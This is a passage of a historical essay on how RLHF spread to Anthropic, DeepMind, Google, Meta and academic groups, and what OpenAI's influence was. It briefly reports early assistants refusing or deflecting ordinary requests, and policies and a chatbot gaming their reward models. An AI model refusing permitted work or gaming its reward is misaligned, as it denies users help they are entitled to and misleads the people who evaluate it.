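Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wanted an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless, and started with the easiest way to get one. They trained seven language models, ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and put a 4,600-word prompt before each conversation. The prompt, which Kaplan and Catherine Olsson had written quickly, consisted of 14 invented conversations with a polite, accurate assistant. The assistant didn't refuse a harmful request in any of them, yet models given the prompt often avoided causing harm. DeepMind's researchers were prompting Gopher in much the same way at the time.

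The prompt worked best on large models. Bigger models wrote more toxic text without it, but with the prompt, toxicity seemed to fall as models grew. The prompt made small models worse at writing Python code but made the two largest better.

A long prompt costs computing power at every reply and takes up space that the conversation could use. The team therefore trained a copy of the model to behave as if the prompt were there, which they called context distillation. Training minimises

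$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is ordinary text, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the copy. The original model reads the prompt and then the text, and the copy reads only the text. Training moves the copy's predictions of each next word towards the original's.

Training the copy on the prompt itself would have a different effect. A model that has just read the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts that 64 comes next. Training a model on that list makes it better at predicting such lists, but does not make it predict that the next text it reads will start with 64. Distillation aims to make the copy predict text as if it had just read the prompt, and it mostly worked, since contractors preferred the prompted model to the distilled one only about 53% of the time.

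### Reward models against imitation

Askell and colleagues then asked when a reward model (they call it a preference model) does better than imitation. OpenAI's 2020 paper had found a large advantage for summaries, and Askell and colleagues write that one of their motives was to learn when to expect such gains. They trained each reward model with the loss

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{bad}} - r_{\text{good}}}\right)$$

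which is $-\log P$ from the Bradley–Terry formula written another way. They credit it to the joint 2017 paper.

Anthropic's researchers used nine datasets to compare reward models with models trained by imitation. Each model had to pick the best of two or more answers. The reward model picked the answer it scored highest, and the imitation model picked the one to which it gave the highest probability per word. The methods did about equally well on the six datasets where answers were either right or wrong, such as code that passes or fails its tests. Reward models were much more accurate on the other three, where answers could be better or worse by degrees. One of these three was OpenAI's published collection of summary comparisons, which Anthropic split into 64,000 pairs for training and 29,000 for testing.

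The researchers found this intuitive. When quality is a matter of degree, someone training a model by imitation must either discard all but the best examples or teach the model to copy mediocre ones, whereas a reward model can learn from both the best and the mediocre examples.

This counts only indirectly against Christiano's view that imitation would have worked almost as well as RLHF, because the experiment measured how well models recognise a good answer, while a chatbot has to write one. Askell and colleagues argue that the two abilities should go together, since a model can hardly learn to produce results that its reward model can't recognise.

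Their own contribution to the method was to train reward models on cheap data before using costly human comparisons. This data consisted of millions of pairs from public websites, including answers on Stack Exchange, comments on Reddit, and Wikipedia edits that other editors had reversed as vandalism. The models then needed fewer human comparisons to reach a given accuracy, even when the comparisons concerned something different, such as summaries.

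The paper contains no reinforcement learning. By the end of 2021, Anthropic had published a prompted assistant and a study of reward models, but not an assistant trained with RLHF.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

That assistant appeared in April 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at every turn. Some workers asked for help with a task and chose the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more *harmful* reply. The team collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

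Anthropic supervised this work more loosely than OpenAI had. It gave workers little guidance on what counted as helpful or harmful, and chose which ones to keep based on their writing, without checking how often they agreed with its researchers. Workers and researchers agreed about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in OpenAI's 2020 project. Bai and colleagues hoped that a large and varied dataset would make up for this.

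Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained on only one of them did much worse than chance at picking the reply that was better on the other. A model trained on both could learn when each mattered, and larger models did this better. The largest reward model had 52 billion parameters, as many as the assistant.

Early versions of the assistant were so cautious that they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blamed their data collection. Workers had always picked the worse reply to a harmful request, so the model learned what to avoid but saw few examples of a good response, and it could easily score well by refusing. The team had wanted the assistant to act more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining what is wrong with a request and trying to talk the person out of it. Training on more requests for ordinary help partly fixed the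 problem.

The reward models could also favor the worse of two answers. In one test, the better answer to a question about US presidential elections was an admission of ignorance, and the worse one was a fluent account with mistakes in it. The reward model strongly preferred the fluent account.

### Weekly retraining and the square root of KL

Anthropic's team tested for over-optimisation by splitting the comparisons in half and fitting a reward model to each half. They trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with the other. The two models' scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting the training model's errors. Larger reward models were more robust to this.

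Anthropic gave workers its newest assistants about once a week for five weeks to keep the reward models current as the policy changed. Each time, it added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models and policies from scratch. Workers clearly preferred the resulting assistant. The team ruled out the extra data as the explanation by showing that a policy trained on an even mix of old and new comparisons beat one trained on the same number of comparisons from only the oldest data.

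The weekly cycle was a modest departure from earlier work. The joint 2017 paper had updated its reward model throughout training, and Ziegler and colleagues had retrained theirs 19 times in a single run. A weekly cycle falls somewhere between those more frequent updates and the large batches OpenAI used later.

The paper's most original finding was a regularity in how reward grows. For much of training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence between the policy $\pi$ and its starting point $\pi_0$:

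$$\text{gain in reward} \propto \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

The divergence starts at zero, its minimum, so a small change in the policy raises it in proportion to the square of the change. The reward rises in direct proportion to the change because nobody has yet optimised the starting policy for reward.

In the earlier example, a clear answer gets a reward of 2 and a rambling one gets 1. Raising the chance of the clear answer from 20% to 25% increases the average reward by 0.05, with a divergence of about 0.007. Raising it to 30% instead doubles the gain to 0.10, but the divergence is about 0.028, nearly four times as large.

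Researchers could use the rule to estimate how far a policy has to move to reach a given reward. Bai and colleagues also guess that while the rule holds, training mostly selects among things the model could already do, and that a departure from the rule might mean the model is learning something new. They point out that a similar pattern can be seen in the results Stiennon and colleagues published in 2020, though OpenAI's team had not plotted them this way.

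### How good the assistant was

Anthropic hired professional writers to write good answers to a set of requests, then had crowdworkers compare them with the assistant's answers. The crowdworkers preferred the assistant's answers about 57% of the time (the paper's more detailed account gives 56%). They preferred those of a version trained only to be helpful 51% of the time.

The result makes the assistant look slightly better than it was. The team chose the replies fairly, generating 17 for each request and using the one that its reward model ranked in the middle, but Bai and colleagues thought many of the writers' requests were "softball questions". They could easily have written harder ones themselves. The same assistant made a basic error in one conversation, where it insisted that five is greater than seven.

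RLHF made small models worse at standard tests, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher on most of these tests after RLHF when given no worked examples. RLHF also slightly improved the largest model's Python code, although a good prompt improved it slightly more.

### Beside InstructGPT

Bai and colleagues compared their procedure with InstructGPT's, which OpenAI had published a few weeks earlier. The table follows their comparison, with details from both papers.

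| | InstructGPT | Anthropic, April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | Imitation of contractors' answers | Context distillation only |
| Largest reward model | 6 billion parameters | 52 billion parameters |
| GPT-style training text mixed into the last stage | Yes | No |
| Training to avoid harm | No | Yes, with separate comparisons |
| Source of the comparisons | Mostly models trained by imitation | A series of improving assistants |
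| Algorithm | PPO with a KL penalty | PPO with a very small KL penalty |

Harmlessness training matters most here, because it gave other laboratories the method for teaching refusals that the InstructGPT paper lacked.

Two other differences from InstructGPT make Anthropic's method look like an older version of OpenAI's. Like Ziegler and colleagues in 2019, Anthropic went straight to reinforcement learning without first training the model to imitate good answers. It also did not mix in ordinary training text, a step that first appears in the InstructGPT paper. Amodei and Brown had co-written the 2019 paper and left OpenAI before it published anything about this step. If Anthropic had copied InstructGPT, its method would probably include at least some of what was new in that paper.

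Bai and colleagues left out the mixture because their large models showed little of the decline it was meant to prevent. They attributed this to the models' size, but OpenAI's largest model was more than three times as big as theirs. The two laboratories used mostly different tests, which may explain more of the disagreement than size does.

Anthropic's researchers acknowledged borrowing from OpenAI. Bai and colleagues write that their reinforcement learning follows the approach of OpenAI's 2020 summarisation paper. They also took the KL penalty from that paper, but made it so weak that they thought it might be unnecessary. They set its coefficient to 0.001, and the divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points of reward. A difference of 0.1 would raise the predicted chance that a labeller prefers one response over another from 50% to only about 52.5%.

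Anthropic's researchers also used the reward model's raw score as the reward. They saw "no good reason" for this choice and suspected that punishing bad replies more heavily would work better, but kept it for simplicity because earlier work, such as the 2020 paper, had done the same. This is unusually clear evidence of borrowing, since they adopted a detail they suspected was not the best.

Bai and colleagues also used OpenAI's summary comparisons in this paper. They rewrote the comparisons as conversations in which a user asks for a summary, then trained reward models on a mixture of these and their own data. The mixture did not reduce large models' performance on either task. They acknowledged that public data like this had helped them, published their helpfulness comparisons in return, and complained that other laboratories did not always do the same.

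### Whether Anthropic could have followed InstructGPT

Anthropic's first assistant paper came out about eight weeks before OpenAI announced the new InstructGPT models on 27 January 2022. Ouyang and colleagues call the Anthropic paper concurrent work. It did not use reinforcement learning, so its earlier date does not show whether Anthropic's April 2022 assistant depended on InstructGPT.

The April paper came out less than six weeks after the full InstructGPT paper. Anthropic's weekly retraining took about five weeks by itself, and it followed two earlier rounds in which workers made about 140,000 comparisons. The December paper describes the chat interface with two replies, which Anthropic was already using to collect human feedback. The project was therefore under way before OpenAI announced InstructGPT, whose publication could have affected only the later stages.

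The influence of private knowledge about OpenAI's work is harder to rule out. OpenAI began testing its first InstructGPT model with customers in January 2021, just after Anthropic's founders resigned, so some of them probably knew of the plans. Askell had worked on the project before she left.

The two groups also kept talking. Leike and Jeff Wu, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, commented on Anthropic's first draft, and Christiano discussed the work with its authors. All three, along with OpenAI's Jacob Hilton, gave feedback on the April paper. Ouyang and colleagues thank Kaplan and Ben Mann of Anthropic for comments on the InstructGPT paper. Because people in each group read the other's drafts, publication dates can't show who first thought of a particular detail.

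Both assistants most likely grew out of the work OpenAI had done by the end of 2020. One team stayed at OpenAI and the other left, and each developed the method separately while reading the other's drafts.

### Feedback written by AI

Anthropic made its largest addition in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to be harmless without human judgements of which replies were harmful. They wrote about ten principles, which they called a constitution, and had a model apply them.

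In the first stage, the team gave harmful requests to an assistant that RLHF had trained only to be helpful. If a user asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, it would typically explain how. The team then told the assistant to criticise its reply according to one of the principles and to rewrite it. In the new reply, the assistant called this an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The team repeated this process several times with principles picked at random, then trained a language model to imitate the final versions.

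The second stage is RLHF with an AI model judging the replies to harmful requests. The new model wrote two replies to each request, and the AI judge chose the better one according to a given principle. The team combined these choices with human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on both sets of comparisons, and ran reinforcement learning against it as before.

Crowdworkers judged the result less harmful than assistants trained on human judgements of harm, and about as helpful. It also explained its objections, which the April assistant had often failed to do. Some of this gain may have come from a change in Anthropic's instructions to workers. Workers on the earlier project had rewarded evasive replies, while Anthropic told those in the new test to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. An assistant trained on new human comparisons made under these instructions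 might also have done better than the earlier assistants.

Bai and colleagues say that their method, Constitutional AI, "partially replaces" RLHF. The method still needed human comparisons for helpfulness, an assistant trained by RLHF to write the first replies, and the same reward modelling and reinforcement learning as RLHF. In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic says that Constitutional AI would have been impossible without earlier work on RLHF.

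The aim of Constitutional AI also came partly from OpenAI. Anthropic's researchers wanted AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems, as Christiano, Irving and Leike had proposed in 2018. Amodei co-wrote both of OpenAI's proposals from that year, on debate and on amplification, so he and his colleagues at Anthropic were carrying out a version of a plan he had helped write. But neither proposal includes the constitution or the cycle of criticism and revision, and OpenAI had not published a chat assistant trained this way.

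### Whether to count Anthropic separately

Habryka was right not to count Anthropic as evidence that people without ties to OpenAI would have taken up RLHF, and the record supports him even more clearly than he suggested. Amodei, who had persuaded Christiano to start with real people's feedback, co-authored every major human-feedback paper that OpenAI published before he left. Anthropic's later work therefore can't show that he would have reached the method independently of OpenAI.

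Anthropic's later inventions don't change this. Constitutional AI, separate harmlessness data and the square-root rule are good evidence that its researchers could improve RLHF, but Anthropic still owed its existence to the people who started it.

However, three people who had not signed any OpenAI paper on human feedback did much of the hands-on work. According to the April paper's list of contributions, Yuntao Bai ran most of the RLHF experiments, and Andy Jones and Kamal Ndousse built the training system and implemented PPO. Amodei led the effort to build and test the system, and Brown led the engineering, including the design of the reinforcement learning. Their technical roles were more direct than the one the Sparrow paper lists for Irving, but people who had learned the method from others still ran most of the experiments.

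Anthropic is better evidence about the influence of OpenAI's later work. If OpenAI had closed in January 2021, just after Anthropic's founders left, Anthropic could still have used OpenAI's published method and data. It would have missed some comments on its drafts and whatever it learned from the InstructGPT paper, which seems to have been little. It would probably have published much the same assistant in 2022.

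So apart from its test on real customers' requests, the InstructGPT paper added little that Anthropic would not soon have produced. But Anthropic depended almost completely on the work of 2017 to 2020. Some of the people who did that work were by then at Anthropic, though, and it is odd to describe Amodei and Brown as borrowing from OpenAI a method they had helped to develop there with DeepMind.

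### Why Claude came out after ChatGPT

Accounts of when Anthropic finished Claude differ slightly. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. Perrigo reports that training had just finished that summer, about three months before ChatGPT's release, and Thompson gives August. Anthropic may have been referring to an earlier version than Perrigo and Thompson were. All of these dates are before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT cannot have prompted Anthropic to build Claude.

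Anthropic's explanation for holding Claude back has stayed much the same. In the 2023 statement, the company said that it had chosen to use Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. Amodei later told Perrigo that he had wanted to avoid starting a race to build bigger and more dangerous systems. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he said, adding that it was "not totally clear-cut". He gave the same reason in a podcast interview that NDTV reported in 2026.

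All of this testimony comes from Anthropic, after the event, and it makes the company look responsible. A company of about 50 people may also have had practical reasons to wait, such as the cost of serving many users. But Perrigo estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and the company had already said in its first months of selling Claude that it had held the model back on purpose.

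Anthropic began selling Claude in March 2023. It explained that the gap between its model and the best publicly available ones had narrowed, so a release would do less to push the field forward. ChatGPT had done much to narrow that gap. As with Sparrow, OpenAI's example affected a rival's willingness to release its work but not its ability to build it.

Anthropic may also have influenced OpenAI. Some people in the AI safety community guess that OpenAI's staff heard about Claude in 2022 and released ChatGPT sooner because of it. If they are right, Anthropic helped start the race it was trying to avoid, even though it had not released Claude.

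## Human-feedback research by groups without OpenAI staff

DeepMind and Anthropic both had ties to OpenAI, so neither was the kind of unconnected RLHF team that Habryka asked for. University researchers had been training machines on human judgements since before OpenAI existed, and in 2022 Google and Meta were doing so with very large language models. But neither the university researchers nor Google or Meta had built an assistant with the full RLHF method before ChatGPT came out.

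### Ratings and comparisons before 2017

In 2001 Charles Isbell and colleagues described Cobot, a program that took part in an online text-based world and learned from the people there. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls it the first software agent to learn from both reward and punishment. Peter Stone, one of Cobot's developers, published TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") with Bradley Knox in 2008.

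In TAMER, a person rates an agent's behaviour as it acts. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes a version in which each rating is −1, 0 or 1, and TAMER learns to predict the rating for any action in any situation. If it predicts 0.6 for turning left and the person rates that turn −1, the error is −1.6, so TAMER lowers its prediction. People take a moment to react, so TAMER must also estimate which recent action a rating refers to.

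The agent then takes whichever action has the highest predicted rating. In the joint 2017 paper on RLHF, the policy instead learned to maximise predicted reward over a long run of actions. The distinction isn't strict, since *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) describes a form of TAMER that also looks ahead.

Other academics asked people for comparisons, an approach called preference-based reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as Riad Akrour's papers of 2012 and 2014. Akrour's method learned a reward from comparisons, but only for small problems, and it assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features that researchers had chosen by hand. The joint paper used a neural network instead of this sum, and asked people to compare short clips instead of whole runs. Its method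 took about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour had used, but less than ten times as much human time. Its way of asking for comparisons came from a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and others, who had tested it only on simulated people.

The idea of learning a reward from human judgements therefore did not come from OpenAI, which was founded in December 2015. The joint paper's contribution was to scale the idea up, and others were working on that too. *Deep TAMER* (2017), which appeared three months later, combined TAMER with deep neural networks. Nine people each trained an agent to play the video game Bowling, and after 15 minutes every agent played at least as well as its trainer. One game is limited evidence, and the method used ratings rather than comparisons, but the timing suggests that somebody would have scaled up human feedback within a few years if OpenAI and DeepMind had not.

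### Translation

Translation suits this kind of training because a bilingual person can rate a translation much faster than write one. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, of the University of Maryland and Microsoft, called translation a natural problem for "reinforcement learning from human feedback" in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*. They published it in July 2017, a month after the joint paper, which they did not cite.

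The researchers used a computer to simulate human feedback. They first trained a model on existing translations, then had it translate sentences and scored each result without showing the model a correct translation. The score was BLEU, an automatic measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, usually given out of 100. To imitate real raters, the researchers made the scores coarser, noisier, and harsher or more generous. Undistorted scores improved translations from German by 2.82 points and from Chinese by 1.08. When the noise matched the variation among real raters, the gains shrank by about 30%.

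This work grew out of research on learning from scores alone that had begun by 2015, and it used DeepMind's A2C algorithm. The team had first tried a method from a paper co-written by Ryan Lowe, who later led OpenAI's InstructGPT project, so OpenAI also drew on this academic field by hiring from it.

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) used feedback from real people in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. Kreutzer and others had already tried to learn from 148,000 star ratings on a shopping site, but the results were disappointing, which they blamed on unreliable ratings. This time the team recruited university students in Heidelberg who knew both German and English. Sixteen rated 800 translations on a five-point scale, and 14 compared the same translations in pairs.

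The researchers fitted one reward model to the ratings and another to the comparisons. They based the second on the joint 2017 paper, which they cite. Reinforcement learning raised BLEU from 27.0 to 28.1 with the simpler ratings model and to 27.8 with the comparison model.

OpenAI's researchers preferred comparisons because good labellers used rating scales differently. Kreutzer and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling each person's ratings to a common average and spread, after which raters agreed slightly more than they did on comparisons. The study used too few translations to settle whether ratings or comparisons are better. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) later claimed that nobody had evaluated the reliability of the comparisons in the joint paper or OpenAI's language papers. That is unfair to Stiennon and colleagues,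 who had measured how often their labellers agreed with the researchers.

### Dialogue and summaries

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at MIT (2019) tried to avoid asking people for judgements. They cite the joint paper as an example of making people press a button, which they thought would not scale. Instead, they calculated a reward from how people behaved in conversation. The reward rose when users chatted for longer, sounded happier or typed "ha". The chatbot also earned some reward for asking questions.

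The researchers collected 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 chatbots, trained new chatbots on these exchanges, and had 90 crowdworkers rate the results. Without a KL penalty, a chatbot learned to ask a question every time and use as many words as it could, producing lines such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, the chatbots became polite and cheerful, and scored between 2.3 and 2.6 out of 7 for quality, compared with less than 1.9 for the others.

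But people did not rate the new chatbots' quality above the original model's, according to a footnote in the paper. Reinforcement learning had made users react more warmly without making the conversation better, probably because laughter and long messages are poor measures of quality. The paper's lasting contribution was the KL penalty, which OpenAI borrowed.

The university project closest to OpenAI's was the summariser that Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) describe in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*. The researchers, at universities in Germany and Israel, used existing human ratings of 2,500 news summaries to train a small network on top of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge a summary from the text of the article. Applying the Bradley–Terry formula to pairs of summaries worked slightly better than predicting the ratings directly. This reward model's scores had a correlation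 of about 0.5 with human ratings, compared with about 0.3 for ROUGE, the usual automatic measure, which counts words shared with a reference summary.

They then used the reward model for reinforcement learning. Three people rated summaries of 20 articles from two versions of the same system, one trained on the learned reward and the other on ROUGE. The learned-reward version got the higher rating for 75% of the articles, and the ROUGE version for 15%. But reinforcement learning affected only which sentences the system picked from the article, and a separate model rewrote them.

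Böhm and colleagues' paper came out in September 2019, the same month as OpenAI's first human-feedback paper on language. It does not cite the 2017 paper by OpenAI and DeepMind. It credits the idea of learning from preferences to Gao's earlier work on summaries and the Heidelberg translation study. The Heidelberg team had used the 2017 paper's reward model, so OpenAI's work may have influenced Böhm and colleagues indirectly. Even so, this is the best example of researchers reaching a form of RLHF for text without OpenAI. They also thought the idea could improve translation and dialogue.

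### LaMDA

Google had much larger models than any university. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a chat model with 137 billion parameters that took slightly more computation to train than GPT-3. The paper appeared in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT.

Crowdworkers chatted with Google's model, and others judged each of its replies on its own, whereas OpenAI's labellers compared several answers. In 6,400 conversations, Google's labellers marked whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting. Sensibleness alone would have been a poor target, because a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scores 70% on it. In another 8,000 conversations, the labellers marked whether replies broke any of a list of safety rules.

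The team trained LaMDA to predict these labels as well as to write replies. When a user writes something, LaMDA drafts several replies, drops those it predicts to be unsafe, and ranks the rest by

$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

In an invented example, a bland reply has probabilities of 0.95, 0.3 and 0.2, for a score of 3.35, and a livelier one has 0.6, 0.9 and 0.6, for a score of 3.30. LaMDA sends the bland reply because the score counts the first probability, sensibleness, three times.

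Google also used the predicted labels to choose training examples. LaMDA scored 2.5 million lines of conversation from its original training text, and the team trained it to imitate the best 800,000. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 in a similar way, but Google's examples came from existing conversations and were chosen by the model. In the last stage, crowdworkers looked up facts and corrected LaMDA's replies, and LaMDA learned to do the same.

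Google used predictions of human judgement to rank LaMDA's replies and select training examples, but never as the reward in reinforcement learning. The gains were still large. Raters found 92.3% of LaMDA's replies sensible, a level that Thoppilan and colleagues thought might otherwise take a model many times larger. Known sources supported 73.2% of its replies that made factual claims. When the model answered questions as Mount Everest, people found 65% of its replies helpful, up from 18% before this training. Safety and factual support remained well below human levels.

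The paper cites neither the joint 2017 paper nor OpenAI's 2020 summarisation paper. It does cite GPT-3, WebGPT and a 2021 OpenAI paper on changing a model's values with a small set of examples, which the team compares to its own safety training. The team also had at least one personal link to OpenAI through David Luan, whom it thanks in the acknowledgements. Luan co-wrote the GPT-2 paper at OpenAI before he joined Google, but he is not an author of OpenAI's main human-feedback papers, and nothing in Google's method suggests that it came from those papers.

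### BlenderBot 3

Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 3 in August 2022. Its largest version had 175 billion parameters, the same as GPT-3. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued in *BlenderBot 3* that relying on paid crowdworkers does not scale and may not reflect what real users want. To learn from the public instead, Meta put the chatbot on a website open to adults in the United States, who could mark each message with a thumbs up or down and explain what was wrong.

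The team had already compared several ways of learning from feedback, using crowdworkers and smaller models. The best of these models gave a good response 49.3% of the time before any feedback. Using good-or-bad labels to rerank its replies raised this to 53.7%. A newer method called DIRECTOR reached 55.5% with the same labels. It adds a second output that judges whether each possible next word leads towards a bad reply. Training the model to imitate corrections to the step that went wrong, such as a better search query, reached 56.7%. Combining corrections with DIRECTOR reached 59.1%.

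BlenderBot 3 used only the corrections, so its training was supervised. The researchers planned to use the other findings, including DIRECTOR, in the next version. The methods they compared did not include reinforcement learning.

They knew about RLHF, however, and cite the InstructGPT paper and Anthropic's April 2022 paper as examples of ranking possible responses. They also mixed some of the original training text into the later training, and note that InstructGPT's developers had done something similar. Jason Weston, the paper's last author, had been publishing since 2016 on how chatbots can learn from people's replies. Meta's researchers had their own tradition of human-feedback research and continued it after reading about OpenAI's.

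Relying on the public also meant getting feedback from trolls, a problem OpenAI mostly avoided by using trained contractors. In a test of learning from users, the error rate was 4% when all users were helpful and 31% when half were trolls. The best method for filtering out trolls reduced it to 12%.

### What was missing

The university projects and the company chatbots lacked different things.

| Work | Human judgements | Model that predicts them | Reinforcement learning | Very large language model |
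|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2017 | Simulated | No | Yes | No |
| Kreutzer and colleagues, 2018 | 800 translations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jaques and colleagues, 2019 | Reactions in 14,232 exchanges | No, a fixed formula | Yes | No |
| Böhm and colleagues, 2019 | 2,500 summaries | Yes | Yes | No |
| LaMDA, 2022 | Labels on 14,400 conversations | Yes | No | Yes |
| BlenderBot 3, 2022 | Ratings, comments and corrections | Tested but not released | No | Yes |

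By November 2022, DeepMind and Anthropic were the only groups outside OpenAI that had used reinforcement learning with very large language models. The academics had used reinforcement learning but had no models of that size. Google and Meta had such models but did not use reinforcement learning.

Google arguably came close to RLHF with LaMDA, which already gave every reply a score based on human judgements. Google only had to use that score as a reward and add a KL penalty, and both techniques were in published papers. It also employed many reinforcement learning specialists. Its sister company DeepMind took this step with Sparrow eight months after the LaMDA paper.

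But Google and Meta also had years to adopt the method. The joint paper came out in 2017, and by 2020 anyone could download OpenAI's code and comparisons. Google published Meena, the chatbot that preceded LaMDA, in early 2020. Meta's researchers had read the InstructGPT paper and still chose another method for their next version.

A shortage of data can't have held back Google or Meta. Google, for one, had paid for labels on a scale comparable to InstructGPT's. The companies more likely lacked a reason. OpenAI had customers who typed requests into GPT-3 and got poor answers, which gave it a problem to fix and realistic prompts to train on. Google and Meta were building chatbots for conversation. Being interesting helps a chatbot with small talk, but someone who wants a letter rewritten cares more about whether it follows the request. Shuster and colleagues point out that a chatbot can learn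 small talk by copying its users, but this fails when people treat it as an assistant.

These groups also had little evidence that reinforcement learning was worth the extra effort for chat. Google got good results by generating several draft replies and ranking them, and adding reinforcement learning to this method in Sparrow later improved the results only a little.

Habryka was right about these two companies, since neither had an RLHF pipeline before ChatGPT. But their work also supports Christiano's claim that others would train on human judgements once language models were good enough, as both companies did so with a cruder method. If OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had all avoided RLHF, the first popular chatbot would probably have been something like LaMDA, with reinforcement learning added later to avoid drafting several replies each time. Nobody trained a version of LaMDA with RLHF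 for comparison, so it is hard to say how much worse such a chatbot would have been.

### Google and Meta after ChatGPT

Google announced Bard in February 2023 and built its first version on LaMDA, a model it had described a year earlier, so it can't have learned how to make that model from ChatGPT. ChatGPT's example did make Google more willing to let the public use such a model. Google could also learn RLHF from DeepMind, so any later use of the method at Google need not have come from OpenAI's papers.

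*A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) identifies RLHF as a notable difference between Meta's first LLaMA model and Llama 2, which followed in July 2023. *Quo Vadis ChatGPT?* (2024) describes Llama 2's training as similar to ChatGPT's, and attributes a wave of open models to the race that ChatGPT started. That attribution is wrong for at least one model on its list, BLOOM, which was released several months before ChatGPT.

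The BlenderBot 3 paper is better evidence of what changed at Meta. In August 2022 Meta's researchers knew about RLHF but planned to use DIRECTOR next. Less than a year later Meta released a model trained with RLHF. The paper on that model, *Llama 2* (2023), by Touvron, Martin and colleagues, shares four authors with the BlenderBot 3 paper. ChatGPT is the most likely reason for the switch, although the dates alone can't prove it. Meta's researchers had learned about RLHF partly from OpenAI's papers, and may have learned just as much from Anthropic's. If ChatGPT did prompt the switch, OpenAI also gave Meta a reason to use the method.

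Adopting RLHF after ChatGPT doesn't show whether a company would have developed the method independently, because by 2023 OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had all published working versions of it and everyone could see how popular the resulting assistants were. Meta released Llama 2 less than eight months after ChatGPT, which suggests that the method was easy to copy.

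## What the lines of descent imply for credit and blame

OpenAI's share of the credit or blame for RLHF depends on what would have happened without its contributions. People who ask this may have different contributions in mind: the 2017 paper it wrote with DeepMind, its own papers on language models from 2019 to 2022, or its employment of Irving and Anthropic's founders before they left. Some critics ask more broadly what would have happened if nobody at any laboratory had worked on RLHF for the sake of safety.

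### What to imagine away

The table gives a rough judgement, based on each group's record, of what groups outside OpenAI would still have produced by the end of 2022.

| Imagined away | Other groups' work that would probably survive |
|---|---|
| The 2017 paper | University research on human ratings, LaMDA, BlenderBot 3 |
| OpenAI's language-model papers, 2019 to 2022 | The same, plus DeepMind's virtual characters and perhaps weaker versions of Sparrow and Anthropic's assistant |
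| Irving's and the Anthropic founders' years at OpenAI | University research, DeepMind's virtual characters, LaMDA, some chatbot from Meta |
| All safety-motivated work on RLHF | University research, LaMDA, BlenderBot 3 |

If the 2017 paper had never been written, the same projects would still exist as if there had been no safety-motivated work at all, but the loss would not have lasted as long. Christiano and Leike would still have wanted to train models on human judgements, and they or the developers of Deep TAMER would probably have scaled the idea up within a few years. If nobody had wanted RLHF for safety, it would have had to wait until a company expected to make money from it.

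To isolate OpenAI's part in the 2017 paper, we would need to know whether its DeepMind authors would have written something similar without OpenAI, and we can't tell from the participants' accounts.

How much OpenAI's language papers mattered to other laboratories depends on whether we imagine the research unpublished or never done. If OpenAI had done the research but kept it secret, Anthropic would have lost little, because Amodei and Brown had taken part in it. DeepMind would have lost more, because Irving had left OpenAI before the 2020 results. If OpenAI had never done the research, both laboratories would have had to work out how to apply RLHF to text themselves, with some help from Jaques, who had already published the KL penalty, and from Böhm and colleagues, who were training their summariser. If only the InstructGPT paper had been missing, very little would have changed, because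 GopherCite and Anthropic's assistant were already under way.

If Irving and Anthropic's founders had never worked at OpenAI, much more would have changed than their knowledge of RLHF. GPT-3 might have come later without the founders who worked on it, and DeepMind would have lacked the example that helped persuade it to invest in language models. In a narrower counterfactual, they join OpenAI but never leave. GPT-3 would then have arrived on time, Anthropic wouldn't exist, and DeepMind would have built something like Sparrow up to a year later.

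### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two groups outside OpenAI each have a 50% chance of building an RLHF chatbot within a year, and we remove some part of OpenAI's work. If neither group needed that part and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. If both needed it, the chance is zero. If these two cases are equally likely, the overall chance is 0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 0, or 37.5%.

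The lines of descent matter because if DeepMind and Anthropic both depended on the same earlier work, they are not two independent chances of replacing it. Someone who counted rival laboratories without asking where their methods came from would put the chance of replacement at 75% every time.

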